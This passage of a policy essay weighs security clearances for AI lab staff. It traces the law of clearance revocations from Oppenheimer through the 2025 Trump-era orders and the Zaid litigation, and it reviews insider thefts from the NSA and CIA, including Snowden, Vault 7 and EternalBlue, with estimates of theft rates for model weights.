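Both sides can be partly right. Without the Chevalier story, Strauss would have had a much weaker case. But the commission knew about the story when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, and nobody produced evidence that he had since become more likely to leak. Eisenhower's stricter rule and the fear of McCarthy explain some of the commission's reversal. The policy disputes probably explain much of the rest, since they had turned Strauss and Borden against Oppenheimer and supplied one of the formal charges.

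### What it meant for other scientists

In June 1954, about half the scientists at Los Alamos, 494 in all, signed a petition against the board's decision. They said the government was free to choose its advisers, but should not use the security system to get rid of a "loyal but unwanted consultant". They also warned that the decision would make it harder to recruit good scientists for weapons work. Most stayed in their jobs, and nobody knows how many kept their doubts about policy to themselves.

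When Eisenhower nominated Strauss as Secretary of Commerce in 1959, scientists told the Senate that he had used the security programme against Oppenheimer and others who disagreed with him. The Senate rejected him by 49 to 46. The vote held to account an official who had abused his power, but it came five years after the hearing and did not reopen Oppenheimer's case.

One case can't show how often officials did this. Oppenheimer was famous, had four lawyers, and could call former commissioners as witnesses. The government also printed the record of his hearing. A junior physicist would have had far less help, and the public might never have heard of him.

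Like Oppenheimer, the physicist Isidor Rabi advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but he kept his clearance and in 1954 chaired the advisory committee that Oppenheimer had led. A scientist could apparently disagree and keep his clearance if his file contained little else against him. One with old Communist friends, or a lie on record, had much more reason to keep quiet.

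## Clearance revocations from 2018 to 2026

The Atomic Energy Commission gave Oppenheimer written charges and a hearing before it revoked his clearance. Since 2025, President Trump has ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of former officials, lawyers and a cybersecurity executive without written charges or a hearing. Many of these people had investigated, sued or publicly contradicted him. Several judges have ruled against the government, mainly because officials skipped the usual procedure. The law offers much less protection when officials follow that procedure.

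### How the courts came to defer

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a private company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the Navy withdrew his clearance over alleged Communist associations, relying partly on informants he never got to question. His employer had no work for him without a clearance, and he eventually became a draftsman at about a quarter of his old salary.

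In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorised officials to revoke Greene's clearance without letting him confront his accusers. The justices avoided deciding whether the Constitution guaranteed him that chance, so they left open whether a more explicit order could have denied it.

President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an executive order for contractors' staff. The order, which is still in force, normally requires officials to give them written reasons, a chance to reply and appear in person, and an opportunity to cross-examine hostile witnesses. These protections and the 1995 order's rules on explanations and appeals make up the ordinary process, which the recent cases bypassed.

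The leading case on the role of judges is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his past drinking problems and his criminal convictions, two of which he had left off his application. Every job at the base required a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals.

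The Court held, five to three, that the Board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and whether it had followed the required steps, but not whether the denial was right. In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Harry Blackmun called a clearance decision a prediction that outsiders lack the expertise to make. He wrote that these decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials".

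Blackmun also wrote that the President's power over secrets comes from his role as commander in chief and does not depend on Congress. Presidents' lawyers have relied on that passage ever since. *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009), a paper for the Law Library of Congress, objects that officials now cite the case to support almost unchecked presidential power, although it was originally about what Congress had meant by a statute.

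Four months after *Egan*, the Court decided *Webster v. Doe*, a case brought by an employee whom the CIA had dismissed after he told the agency he was gay. The justices held that he could not challenge the dismissal under ordinary administrative law but could bring constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. The case concerned a dismissal rather than a clearance revocation, and lower courts have disagreed about how much it helps people who challenge revocations.

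### What a judge can review

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, separates the decision itself from the way officials reached it. Judge Amir Ali set out its rulings in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). They lead to roughly these answers:

| The person's complaint | Can a judge decide it? |
|---|---|
| Officials were wrong to think she couldn't be trusted | No |
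| Officials assessed her individually, but their real motive was to punish her speech | No, under a 2024 ruling |
| Officials used unconstitutional methods to gather information about her | Yes |
| A colleague knowingly gave security staff false information, in breach of employment discrimination law | Yes |
| Officials revoked her clearance without assessing her at all | Yes, according to five district court rulings that the government has appealed |

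The second row shows the largest gap. In *Lee*, the 2024 case, the D.C. Circuit refused to hear even a free-speech claim because the claim challenged the substance of an individual clearance decision. An official who wants to remove a critic therefore has good reason to open a normal investigation and find an old debt or an unreported trip, since ordering the revocation on television would give the critic a much better case.

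Courts elsewhere may offer less protection. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a woman's claim that officials had revoked her clearance without due process. It held that nobody has a constitutionally protected interest in a clearance. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where most leading AI labs are located, though their staff could try to sue in Washington instead.

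### The whistleblower law

In 2014 Congress made it illegal for agencies to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. An employee can report lawbreaking, abuse of authority or a specific danger to public health or safety. The report can go to an inspector general, the head of the agency or, through set channels, the congressional intelligence committees. A 2018 law extended similar protection to contractors' staff.

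Someone who thinks an agency has retaliated against her can appeal within 90 days, and a panel of three inspectors general may later review the case. The panel can recommend that the agency restore the clearance, but the agency head makes the final decision. The statute does not let her sue over the decision, and she loses its protection if she gives secrets to a journalist.

The arrangement also depends on inspectors general who are willing to offend their superiors. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

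### Brennan and the laptop letter

In August 2018 Trump announced that he was revoking the clearance of John Brennan, who had directed the CIA under President Obama and often criticised Trump on television. The White House accused Brennan of erratic behaviour and of using his access to support wild allegations. But Trump told the *Wall Street Journal* that Brennan was one of the people behind the Russia investigation, which Trump called a sham. More than a dozen former intelligence chiefs protested.

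The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the White House had never completed the paperwork. The announcement may therefore have mattered mostly as a warning to the nine other people whose clearances the White House said it was reviewing.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearances held by John Bolton, his former national security adviser, and 49 former intelligence officials, including Brennan. The 49 had signed a public letter in October 2020 suggesting that the release of emails said to come from Hunter Biden's laptop was a Russian operation. They admitted they had no evidence of Russian involvement, and the laptop turned out to be genuine.

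Trump accused the signers of using the prestige of the intelligence agencies to influence an election. He had some grounds, since Michael Morell, who organised the letter, told Congress that a call from a Biden campaign adviser had prompted it and that he wanted to help Biden win. But the signers had sent their text to the CIA for review before publishing it, so the letter is hard to call a leak. They had written something misleading about politics, which is weak evidence about whether they would keep a secret.

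Bolton's case differs from those of the 49 signers. Trump said Bolton's memoir contained sensitive information, and a judge had found in 2020 that publishing it probably endangered national security. In October 2025 prosecutors charged Bolton with mishandling national defence information, and he pleaded not guilty. An ordinary review might well have ended his access too, but neither he nor the signers received one before the order. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she had revoked the signers' clearances.

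### The law firms

In orders issued from February to April 2025, Trump then suspended clearances at several large law firms, usually for everyone at the firm who held one. According to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*, he targeted Covington & Burling for representing the former special counsel Jack Smith, and complained that Jenner & Block had rehired a prosecutor from the Russia investigation. He accused Perkins Coie of dishonest and dangerous activity, including hiring the company behind a dossier on him in 2016.

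Most of the orders also cut government contracts and barred the firms' staff from federal buildings. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and each won in the district court. Other big firms settled and together promised hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of free legal work for causes the administration supported, according to the Associated Press's *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026).

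Revoking clearances was only part of the threat, so nobody can say how many firms would have settled over that alone. But the settlements show that a president can get valuable concessions from a private employer by acting against its whole staff, even when the firms that fight him win in court.

### Krebs and SentinelOne

On 9 April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Christopher Krebs, who had led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) during the 2020 election. Trump had dismissed him in November 2020 for saying the election was secure. In the White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump accused him of censoring conservative views through social media companies and of "falsely and baselessly" denying that the election was stolen.

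Little evidence supports the second charge. Courts rejected dozens of lawsuits over the 2020 results, and Trump's own attorney general said he had seen no fraud large enough to change the outcome. The first charge is more debatable. CISA passed complaints about election posts to social media companies, and an appeals court found in 2023 that it had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court threw out that case the next year because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether CISA had broken the law. Trump did not accuse Krebs of leaking anything in the memorandum, but he ordered a separate review to look for leaks.

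Krebs was by then an executive at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. Trump told agencies to suspend the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", until officials had reviewed whether those clearances were in the national interest. Trump's memorandum doesn't link these employees to the 2020 election, and the only reason it gives for suspending their clearances is that they worked for the same company as Krebs.

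SentinelOne said it would cooperate, that fewer than ten employees held clearances, and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later to fight the order without involving the company. Reuters asked more than thirty cybersecurity companies and industry groups about the order, and almost none would comment. The government has apparently never published the result of its review of SentinelOne's staff.

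### Gabbard's list of 37

In August 2025 Gabbard announced that, on Trump's instructions, she had revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials. She accused them as a group of politicising intelligence, failing to protect classified information or falling short of professional standards, but published no evidence about any individual. Several had worked on the intelligence agencies' findings about Russian interference in the 2016 election. Others had signed a 2019 letter supporting an impeachment inquiry into Trump.

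The revocations affected people who still needed their clearances for work. One was Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's chief data scientist and one of its senior experts on AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the list also named a CIA officer who was working undercover. Gabbard defended the revocations partly as a way to protect secrets, but if that report is right, they exposed the officer's identity.

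Gabbard may have had evidence that she couldn't publish, but secrecy can protect an abusive revocation just as well as a well-founded one.

### Mark Zaid's lawsuit

The case of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers, has the fullest court record. He had held a clearance for more than twenty years. In 2019 he represented the whistleblower whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to his first impeachment. Trump called Zaid a "sleazeball" and suggested that he might be sued for treason.

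In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. Four days later, a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke Zaid's clearance. On 22 March, Trump signed a memorandum about Zaid and 14 others, including Joe Biden and the New York attorney general, Letitia James, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*. He wrote that their access was "no longer in the national interest". In an interview, Gabbard agreed that the revocations had been "fun". After the memorandum, agencies cut Zaid off even from documents he had filed for his own clients.

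Zaid sued in May 2025. In court, the government admitted that no agency had assessed him individually. On 23 December, Judge Ali ordered the government to restore the clearance while the case continued. He found that the "sole reason" for revoking it was Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government, and that the revocation had probably violated Zaid's rights to free speech and due process and his clients' right to choose their lawyer. He rejected the explanation that officials were protecting secrets, noting that the President's memorandum didn't mention national security.

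The ruling covers only Zaid, not the others on the list, and Ali accepted that an expert finding against Zaid on security grounds could justify ending his access. An agency could therefore open an ordinary review, and under *Lee* no judge could reconsider the result.

The government restored the clearance in January 2026 and appealed. The D.C. Circuit heard this appeal and the law firms' cases together on 14 May. Deputy Associate Attorney General Abhishek Kambli told the judges that Trump was entitled to rely on the Supreme Court's precedents on clearances. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. Kambli agreed that no court could review such revocations, and said the remedies were impeachment, elections or a new law. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports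 that the government took the same position on revocations based on race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026, and neither appeal had a reported decision by early October. If the government wins, even the limited protection against revocations made without review could disappear.

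In July 2026 another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, ruled that the CIA and Gabbard's office had to follow their own appeal rules when they dismissed officers who had worked on diversity programmes, even though the order came from the top, according to Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*. The case concerned jobs rather than clearances, and the government has asked the full court to reconsider it.

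### How good is the administration's case?

The administration's best argument is that access to secrets exists for the government's benefit. Retired officials often keep clearances so that their successors can consult them, and a president who doesn't want their advice has little reason to maintain their access. For someone like Brennan, losing access was an insult and perhaps an inconvenience, but he could still publish his opinions.

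But this argument doesn't explain why Trump suspended clearances at whole law firms or at SentinelOne, where people needed them for their work. It also doesn't explain why officials skipped a process that would have let them present any evidence of a security risk. Trump's public attacks on Zaid and the similar orders against other lawyers make retaliation by far the most likely explanation in his case. There is less evidence about the 37, because no court has examined Gabbard's reasons in as much detail.

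Critics have accused presidents other than Trump of using access to secrets politically. In 2021 Biden said Trump should not receive the intelligence briefings that former presidents usually get, citing his "erratic behavior". Trump called this a precedent when he cut off Biden's briefings in 2025. These briefings are a courtesy, and a former president does not lose a job when they end.

The FBI's treatment of its own staff under Biden is a closer comparison. It suspended or revoked the clearances of several employees who had criticised its handling of Capitol attack cases, and Republicans in Congress called them whistleblowers. The FBI said that some had broken security rules or refused to do their work. In 2024, after more than two years, it restored the clearance of one of them, Marcus Allen, and gave him back pay. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the department's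 rules did not properly protect employees who were suspended without pay for long periods and claimed retaliation. A long unpaid suspension can therefore seriously harm an employee even if the agency never makes a final decision on the clearance.

### If AI labs required clearances

Today, an engineer who falls out with her employer can move to a competitor. If Congress required a clearance for everyone who works on frontier models, a revocation would shut her out of every leading lab, as it shut Greene out of his profession. Zaid also had to disregard classified information he had already learned. A researcher under the same restriction might be unable to use years of her own work, even at a university.

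The damage from a revocation would depend on how many of a lab's jobs required a clearance. If only the few dozen people who could copy the weights needed one, a lab could move someone who lost it to other work. The lab would have no other job to offer if the government classified the whole project, as was the case at the submarine base where Egan worked.

**Pressure on the employer.** The SentinelOne order would have been much more serious for a lab under state custody, because SentinelOne had fewer than ten cleared employees and could carry on without them. A lab where several hundred researchers needed clearances might have to stop training its models on the day of the order, and would fall behind its competitors even if a judge later ruled in its favour. To avoid such an order, its managers might decline to hire a former official whom the President disliked, or ask an outspoken researcher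 to leave.

A manager could also use the system against his own staff. If an engineer said a model was unsafe to release, the manager could report her to security officials for a real but minor breach of the rules. The officials might then revoke her clearance in good faith, without knowing his motive.

The whistleblower law would help an engineer who reported a serious safety risk to an inspector general. It would help much less if she thought the inspector general feared the President, or if her complaint was about the government's use of the model. Today she could resign and describe the problem in public, subject to her contract. If the details were classified, she could go to prison for disclosing them.

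This effect is easy to exaggerate. Zaid went on representing whistleblowers, and four law firms fought while others settled. Many defence industry engineers report faults in weapons and keep their clearances. Nobody knows how many others keep quiet, and a count of revocations would not include them.

### Writing due process into a new system

Supporters of clearances for AI labs can reply that these are faults in the present rules, and that Congress could write better ones. The D.C. Circuit left room for this in *Lee*, where it said that judges had no manageable standards for reviewing clearance decisions "at least absent congressional action". A statute could supply the standards and expressly allow a judge to hear retaliation claims and examine secret evidence in private.

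The rules would have to be in a statute, because a president can rewrite an executive order. Existing rules gave Zaid the right to notice, reasons and an appeal, but the agencies argued that Trump's memorandum overrode them. Ali disagreed, partly because Trump had told agencies to act "consistent with existing law", but a future president could leave that phrase out.

A law designed with these cases in mind would probably ban officials from suspending a company's whole staff without evidence about each person. It could let them suspend someone immediately, so that a suspected spy didn't keep her access during a long hearing. To keep suspension from becoming a punishment, it could require the government to pay the suspended person's salary and decide the case within a few months. Someone outside the project's chain of command would have to make the decision.

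Even a statute with these protections might not be enough, because the government could argue that Congress has no power to make a president trust someone with secrets. Blackmun's language in *Egan* would support that argument. The Supreme Court has never decided whether such a statute would be constitutional, and until it did, a lab employee could not be sure that the protections would hold up in court.

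Congress could avoid some of this uncertainty by requiring a licence instead of a clearance for most lab staff. Port workers already need a federal identity card that depends on a security check. A worker who is refused a card can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to a federal court. A similar licence could govern access to the weights of a privately owned model without making the model a state secret. A much smaller group, employees who worked with classified intelligence about foreign spies, would still need clearances.

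## The theft of secrets and hacking tools from the NSA and CIA

Presidents have revoked the clearances of people who posed no obvious danger to secrets, and agencies have let people who were stealing secrets in bulk keep theirs. The atomic spies passed on sketches and descriptions that Soviet engineers still had to turn into a bomb, but the insiders of the past fifteen years have mostly taken computer files.

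Some of those files were hacking tools, probably the closest thing to model weights that a government is known to have lost. Many such tools rely on an exploit, code that uses a flaw in software to get into a computer. A thief can copy a tool without anything appearing to be missing, and the copy works as well for him as the original did for the agency.

| Insider | Role and clearance | What he took | Time before discovery | Outcome |
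|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden | NSA contractor and systems administrator, Top Secret | About 1.5 million documents, by the official count | About 11 months | Charged in 2013 but never tried |
| Harold Martin | Contractor at several agencies, up to Top Secret with access to compartments | A huge store of paper and digital files | Nearly 20 years | 9 years in prison |
| The Shadow Brokers' source | Unknown | NSA hacking tools | Unknown | Nobody publicly charged |
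| Joshua Schulte | CIA software developer, Top Secret | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes | Almost 11 months | 40 years in prison, partly for other crimes |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard computer technician, Top Secret | Hundreds of documents | More than a year | 15 years in prison |
| Peter Williams | General manager at a defence contractor, clearance not announced | Eight components of hacking tools | Up to three years | 87 months in prison |

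### Snowden and the missed warning

Edward Snowden got his first Top Secret clearance in 2005, for a job at the reception desk of a University of Maryland research centre. He then became a computer technician at the CIA. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), a supervisor recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour in about seven months.

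In 2009 Edward Snowden went to work for an NSA contractor. The NSA checked a clearance database that the intelligence agencies share, found nothing against him and approved him. About three weeks later an entry appeared in his record, but the NSA did not learn of it. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information because of that entry, yet in 2012 he became a systems administrator for the NSA in Hawaii.

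Investigators had another chance to spot problems with Edward Snowden in 2011, when his clearance came up for periodic review. They didn't speak to his supervisor at the CIA or even confirm that he had worked there. Their only character references were his mother and his girlfriend. His first polygraph test before the move to Hawaii was inconclusive, but he passed a later one before he moved.

Snowden began copying files in bulk in July 2012, a few weeks after a manager reprimanded him over an angry email. As a systems administrator, he needed wide access to keep networks running, and he used it to search other employees' personal drives. Several colleagues let him use their credentials. Another noticed that he was storing far more data than most people and asked why, but accepted an explanation that fitted his job. The NSA discovered the loss only around the time newspapers began publishing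 the documents in June 2013.

The committee concluded that most of the documents concerned military and intelligence matters unrelated to privacy, and that Snowden was not legally a whistleblower because he had not used the official channels. Its staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and relied on officials who had read accounts of interviews with the co-workers. His supporters dispute much of the review, including the total of 1.5 million documents. By August 2016, newspapers had published or mentioned less than 0.1 per cent of that number. Those documents included evidence of a programme for collecting Americans' phone records, which a federal appeals court ruled unlawful in 2015.

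The lesson about controls doesn't depend on his motives. The House Intelligence Committee found that relatively simple measures would have greatly reduced what he took or stopped him altogether. They included automatic alerts for bulk copying, limits on portable storage and a rule that two people approve certain transfers. None of these requires judging a person's character, which investigators had tried to do several times.

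### Martin and the Shadow Brokers

Harold Martin worked for at least seven private companies between 1993 and 2016, and they assigned him to several government agencies. The Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* (2019) summarises his plea agreement, in which he admitted taking classified papers and files home from the late 1990s onwards. He kept some of them in his car.

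Prosecutors first said he had 50 terabytes of data, but the US attorney later said the estimate had fallen significantly, according to an Associated Press report carried by NTD. Both sides agreed there was no evidence that he meant to give the material to anyone. His lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder with undiagnosed autism. His main offence was taking his work home, so an investigator looking for foreign contacts or disloyalty might have found nothing.

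FBI agents searched Martin's home in August 2016, about two weeks after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering stolen NSA hacking tools online. Investigators alleged that he had access to the same information and that his Twitter account had sent messages hours before the group's first posts. Politico later reported that the tip about those messages came from Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Prosecutors never charged him with that theft or linked him to the group.

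No one has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools. An insider may have taken them, or foreign hackers may have found them on a computer outside the NSA's protected networks. The NSA lost control of dangerous tools either way, but the case can't be confidently counted as an insider theft.

### What one stolen exploit did

The group's most damaging release came on 14 April 2017 and included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a patch in March, a month before the release, but many organisations had not installed it.

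On 12 May, four weeks after the release, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least a third of hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department put the cost at £92 million. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

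NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world and destroyed their data. A former White House official put the total damage at about $10 billion. In 2020 US prosecutors said that three victims had together lost nearly $1 billion.

The stolen exploit was only one cause of this damage. NotPetya began with a compromised Ukrainian accounting program and could spread without the exploit. Organisations that left their systems unpatched for months share some of the blame. But within eleven weeks of the release, two governments hostile to the United States had used an American tool in attacks that hurt hospitals and businesses in allied countries.

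A stolen AI model could be worse than a stolen hacking tool in one respect, because nobody can remotely change the thief's copy. Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue used, which protected every computer that installed the patch. A lab whose model was stolen could only wait for better defences or newer models to make it less useful. However, a thief needs expensive computers to run a frontier model, while EternalBlue ran on almost any computer.

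### Vault 7 and the CIA's account of its failures

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence from 2012 to 2016. After a feud with another developer, his managers moved him to a different branch in March 2016. The following month he restored his own control of a project after losing it. The Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* (2024) describes how managers noticed, warned him and ordered the removal of the developers' administrator privileges.

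They had correctly identified the man and his offence, but they did not check thoroughly enough that he had lost his access. He had secretly kept a way into one server, and on 20 April he used it to copy the centre's entire archive of tools. He sent the files to WikiLeaks, and the CIA noticed nothing until WikiLeaks started to publish them on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7.

In 2020, a jury convicted former CIA software engineer Joshua Schulte of contempt of court and lying to investigators but couldn't agree on the main charges, which concerned the theft of CIA hacking tools. In 2022, a second jury found him guilty of the theft. His 40-year sentence, imposed in 2024, also covers crimes involving child sexual abuse images, so it doesn't show how severely courts punish leaks alone. Prosecutors said the disclosures cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars.

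The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. The task force could not determine exactly how much Schulte had taken because the network he used had no proper monitoring. It estimated at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so 34 terabytes could hold 17 such models.

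The task force found that security at the centre had become "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, old data stayed available indefinitely, and most of the sensitive cyber weapons were not kept in separate compartments. Managers had concentrated on building weapons and had no plan to limit the damage if the tools got out. The reviewers blamed a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security, a criticism that people also make of AI labs.

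The network nevertheless met all of the CIA's own requirements and was officially accredited. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2012 national policy under which agencies are supposed to monitor user activity on all classified networks. The CIA did so on its main office system but let the teams that ran specialised systems largely police themselves. No single officer was responsible for the security of all these systems. A government that took over an AI lab could easily repeat this mistake, because the model's developers would have good reasons to ask for exemptions.

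The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the archive's folder of finished tools. That folder was better protected than the rest of the archive and, at several terabytes, harder to move. This is mildly encouraging for AI labs that want to protect weights by limiting how much data can leave a building, though the task force was inferring what unpublished material WikiLeaks had.

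The reviewers' most worrying conclusion was that if the thief had worked for a foreign state and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". They said the same was true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's specialised systems. The public learned of these findings only because prosecutors introduced the report as evidence at Schulte's trial. Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* (2020).

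### Teixeira's supervisors

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer networks at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. His job gave him access to top-secret intelligence that he had no need to read. From 2022 he shared some of it, including material on the war in Ukraine, with friends in an online chat group. Officials found out in April 2023, after copies had spread to more public sites.

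In the autumn of 2022, Teixeira's supervisors told him to stop taking notes on intelligence and searching for material outside his job, and in January 2023 a colleague saw him reading unrelated intelligence again. CBS News reported in *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed" to take action* (2023) that Air Force investigators found his unit had failed to take proper action after at least four security incidents. The investigators held Teixeira alone responsible for the leak, but said his unit had "enabled" it by supervising his access poorly. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people.

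Some members of the unit had withheld details because they feared that security officials would overreact. Strict penalties can discourage reporting in this way, because colleagues who think a report will end someone's career may prefer to handle the matter themselves. A security office that a president had used against his critics would probably receive even fewer reports.

The Defense Department had announced in 2021 that all its cleared staff were under continuous vetting, but automated record searches would not show that a technician was reading the wrong files at work. The people who sat near Teixeira had better information about his conduct than those searches could provide.

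### Williams and the private contractor

In the case of Peter Williams, the insider was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Williams is Australian and, according to Lawfare, had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency.

Over three years Williams stole eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He also signed contracts to provide technical support. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) puts the company's loss at $35 million. Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million and luxury goods.

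The department's announcement does not mention a security clearance, though work like Trenchant's normally requires one. Investigators would have had plenty to check about his nationality and former employer. But he had spent years doing similar work for a close American ally, and his motive seems to have been money.

SecurityWeek reports that Williams had blamed one of Trenchant's developers for a leak and fired him. If that is right, Williams, himself a thief, used his authority over security to punish an employee who may well have been innocent. Schulte's managers at least noticed his first offence, but Williams ran the business, so an employee who suspected him would have had to go to his superiors.

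Trenchant worked for governments in a field they watch closely, and a state AI project would probably rely on contractors like it, so the theft is relevant to state custody even though supporters of custody could call it a failure of private industry. Prosecutors charged Williams with stealing trade secrets, as they did the former Google engineer, so they didn't need state custody of the tools to send him to prison.

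### Whether the reforms worked

The NSA responded to Snowden with a programme called Secure the Net, which eventually had 40 parts. The agency's director wanted all of them finished by June 2015, and that month the NSA told Congress it had completed 34. Congress then asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to check.

In August 2016 the auditors reported on seven parts that concerned privileged users, the people with the kind of wide access that Snowden had.

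| Reform | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A new system of graded administrator access | Effective |
| A count of systems administrators, with unneeded access removed | Effective |
| Two people required for access to data centres | Partly effective |
| A second proof of identity for administrators | Partly effective |
| Technology to watch what privileged users do | Not effective |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective |
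| Fewer people allowed to move data on portable storage | Not effective |

Before the Snowden leak, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. Officials gave the Director of National Intelligence a figure from a spreadsheet that they later said they no longer had. They also withdrew privileges from some users and made them reapply, then counted the new total as a reduction. The number of privileged users and the number of people authorised to move data on portable storage both rose steadily afterwards. Auditors also found unlocked equipment racks at sites in Texas, Utah and North Carolina.

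NSA managers called their progress "a good news story" and said they had needed to act quickly while the agency carried on with its work. The auditors accepted that the NSA had reduced some risks. They had picked these seven parts because they considered them especially important, and the other 33 may have gone better. But the agency had reported several reforms as complete when they were not, and only outside auditors with access to its buildings could have shown this.

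Agencies were also slow to learn from one another's breaches. Schulte stole hacking tools from the CIA almost three years after Snowden's documents appeared, and the CIA's task force admitted that the agency had moved too slowly despite "successive breaches" elsewhere in government. In 2016 the House committee noted that the CIA still did not require a second proof of identity from users of its main and specialised systems.

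In 2019 the NSA's security director said the agency had improved its network security and was monitoring its staff more closely, though she did not claim to have removed the risk. She may be right about the improvements, since no later theft from the NSA on the scale of Snowden's has become public. But the audit is ten years old, and little public evidence shows how well the NSA's controls work now.

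Vetting reform is easier to follow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the clearance process on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018. The Defense Department still hasn't finished the new vetting computer system it began building in 2016. GAO also found that first-time Top Secret clearances took longer on average from 2022 to 2025, though officials report an improvement since then. The main achievement is that agencies have enrolled all national security staff in continuous vetting, according to official figures cited in GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025).

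Continuous vetting would probably have helped with Snowden, if it had passed the CIA's concerns to the NSA. It seems less likely to have stopped Martin, Schulte or Williams, whose thefts left few traces in public records until investigators began looking for them. Better controls on what people can copy would have made all these thefts harder, and a lab could adopt most of those controls without security clearances.

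### Measuring breaches against millions of clearances

Agencies trust a very large number of people with secrets, so these cases may make them look more careless than they are. The Director of National Intelligence counted about 5.1 million people eligible for classified information in October 2013 and about 4.2 million in October 2019. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2026) lists inaccurate or incomplete figures in official clearance statistics under eight reporting requirements, but the total is undoubtedly in the millions.

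If about 4 million people held clearances at any time, the twelve years from 2012 to 2023 included 48 million person-years of cleared service. Snowden, Martin, Schulte and Teixeira therefore represent one such thief per 12 million person-years. Other people also leaked or spied during that period, but even a hundred times as many would be one per 120,000 person-years. The invented risk used earlier for a vetted lab, 1 in 20,000 per person per year, would mean 200 serious breaches a year among 4 million people.

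This may overstate how well the clearance system works, because most people with clearances are soldiers, clerks and engineers who never have access to anything as dangerous as the CIA's archive of hacking tools. Suppose instead that 5,000 people could reach such archives at the NSA and CIA. Over ten years they would have worked 50,000 person-years. If insiders were behind both Vault 7 and the Shadow Brokers, there was one major theft for every 25,000 person-years, which is close to the invented figure.

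The number 5,000 is also a guess, and two thefts are too few for a reliable rate. Still, the second calculation is more relevant to AI, because the people who can copy a lab's weights are more like the CIA's tool developers than like an average soldier with a Secret clearance. At one theft per 25,000 years of service, cutting the number of people with access from 5,000 to 50 would increase the expected time between thefts from about five years to about 500.

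Agencies rarely announce that they turned away a dishonest applicant or caught an employee before he copied anything. A spy who doesn't apply because he expects to fail the background check leaves no record. The public therefore mostly sees the clearance system's failures, and anyone who judges the system by famous cases will underrate it.

Hidden failures have the opposite effect. Snowden, Schulte and the Shadow Brokers became famous because someone published what they had taken, and Teixeira's friends spread his documents. Martin published nothing and went undetected for nearly two decades, until investigators were looking for the Shadow Brokers' source. A foreign intelligence service that stole model weights would want to keep the theft secret, so the thefts that matter most for AI may be the ones least likely to become public. Nobody can tell whether hidden successes outnumber hidden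 failures.

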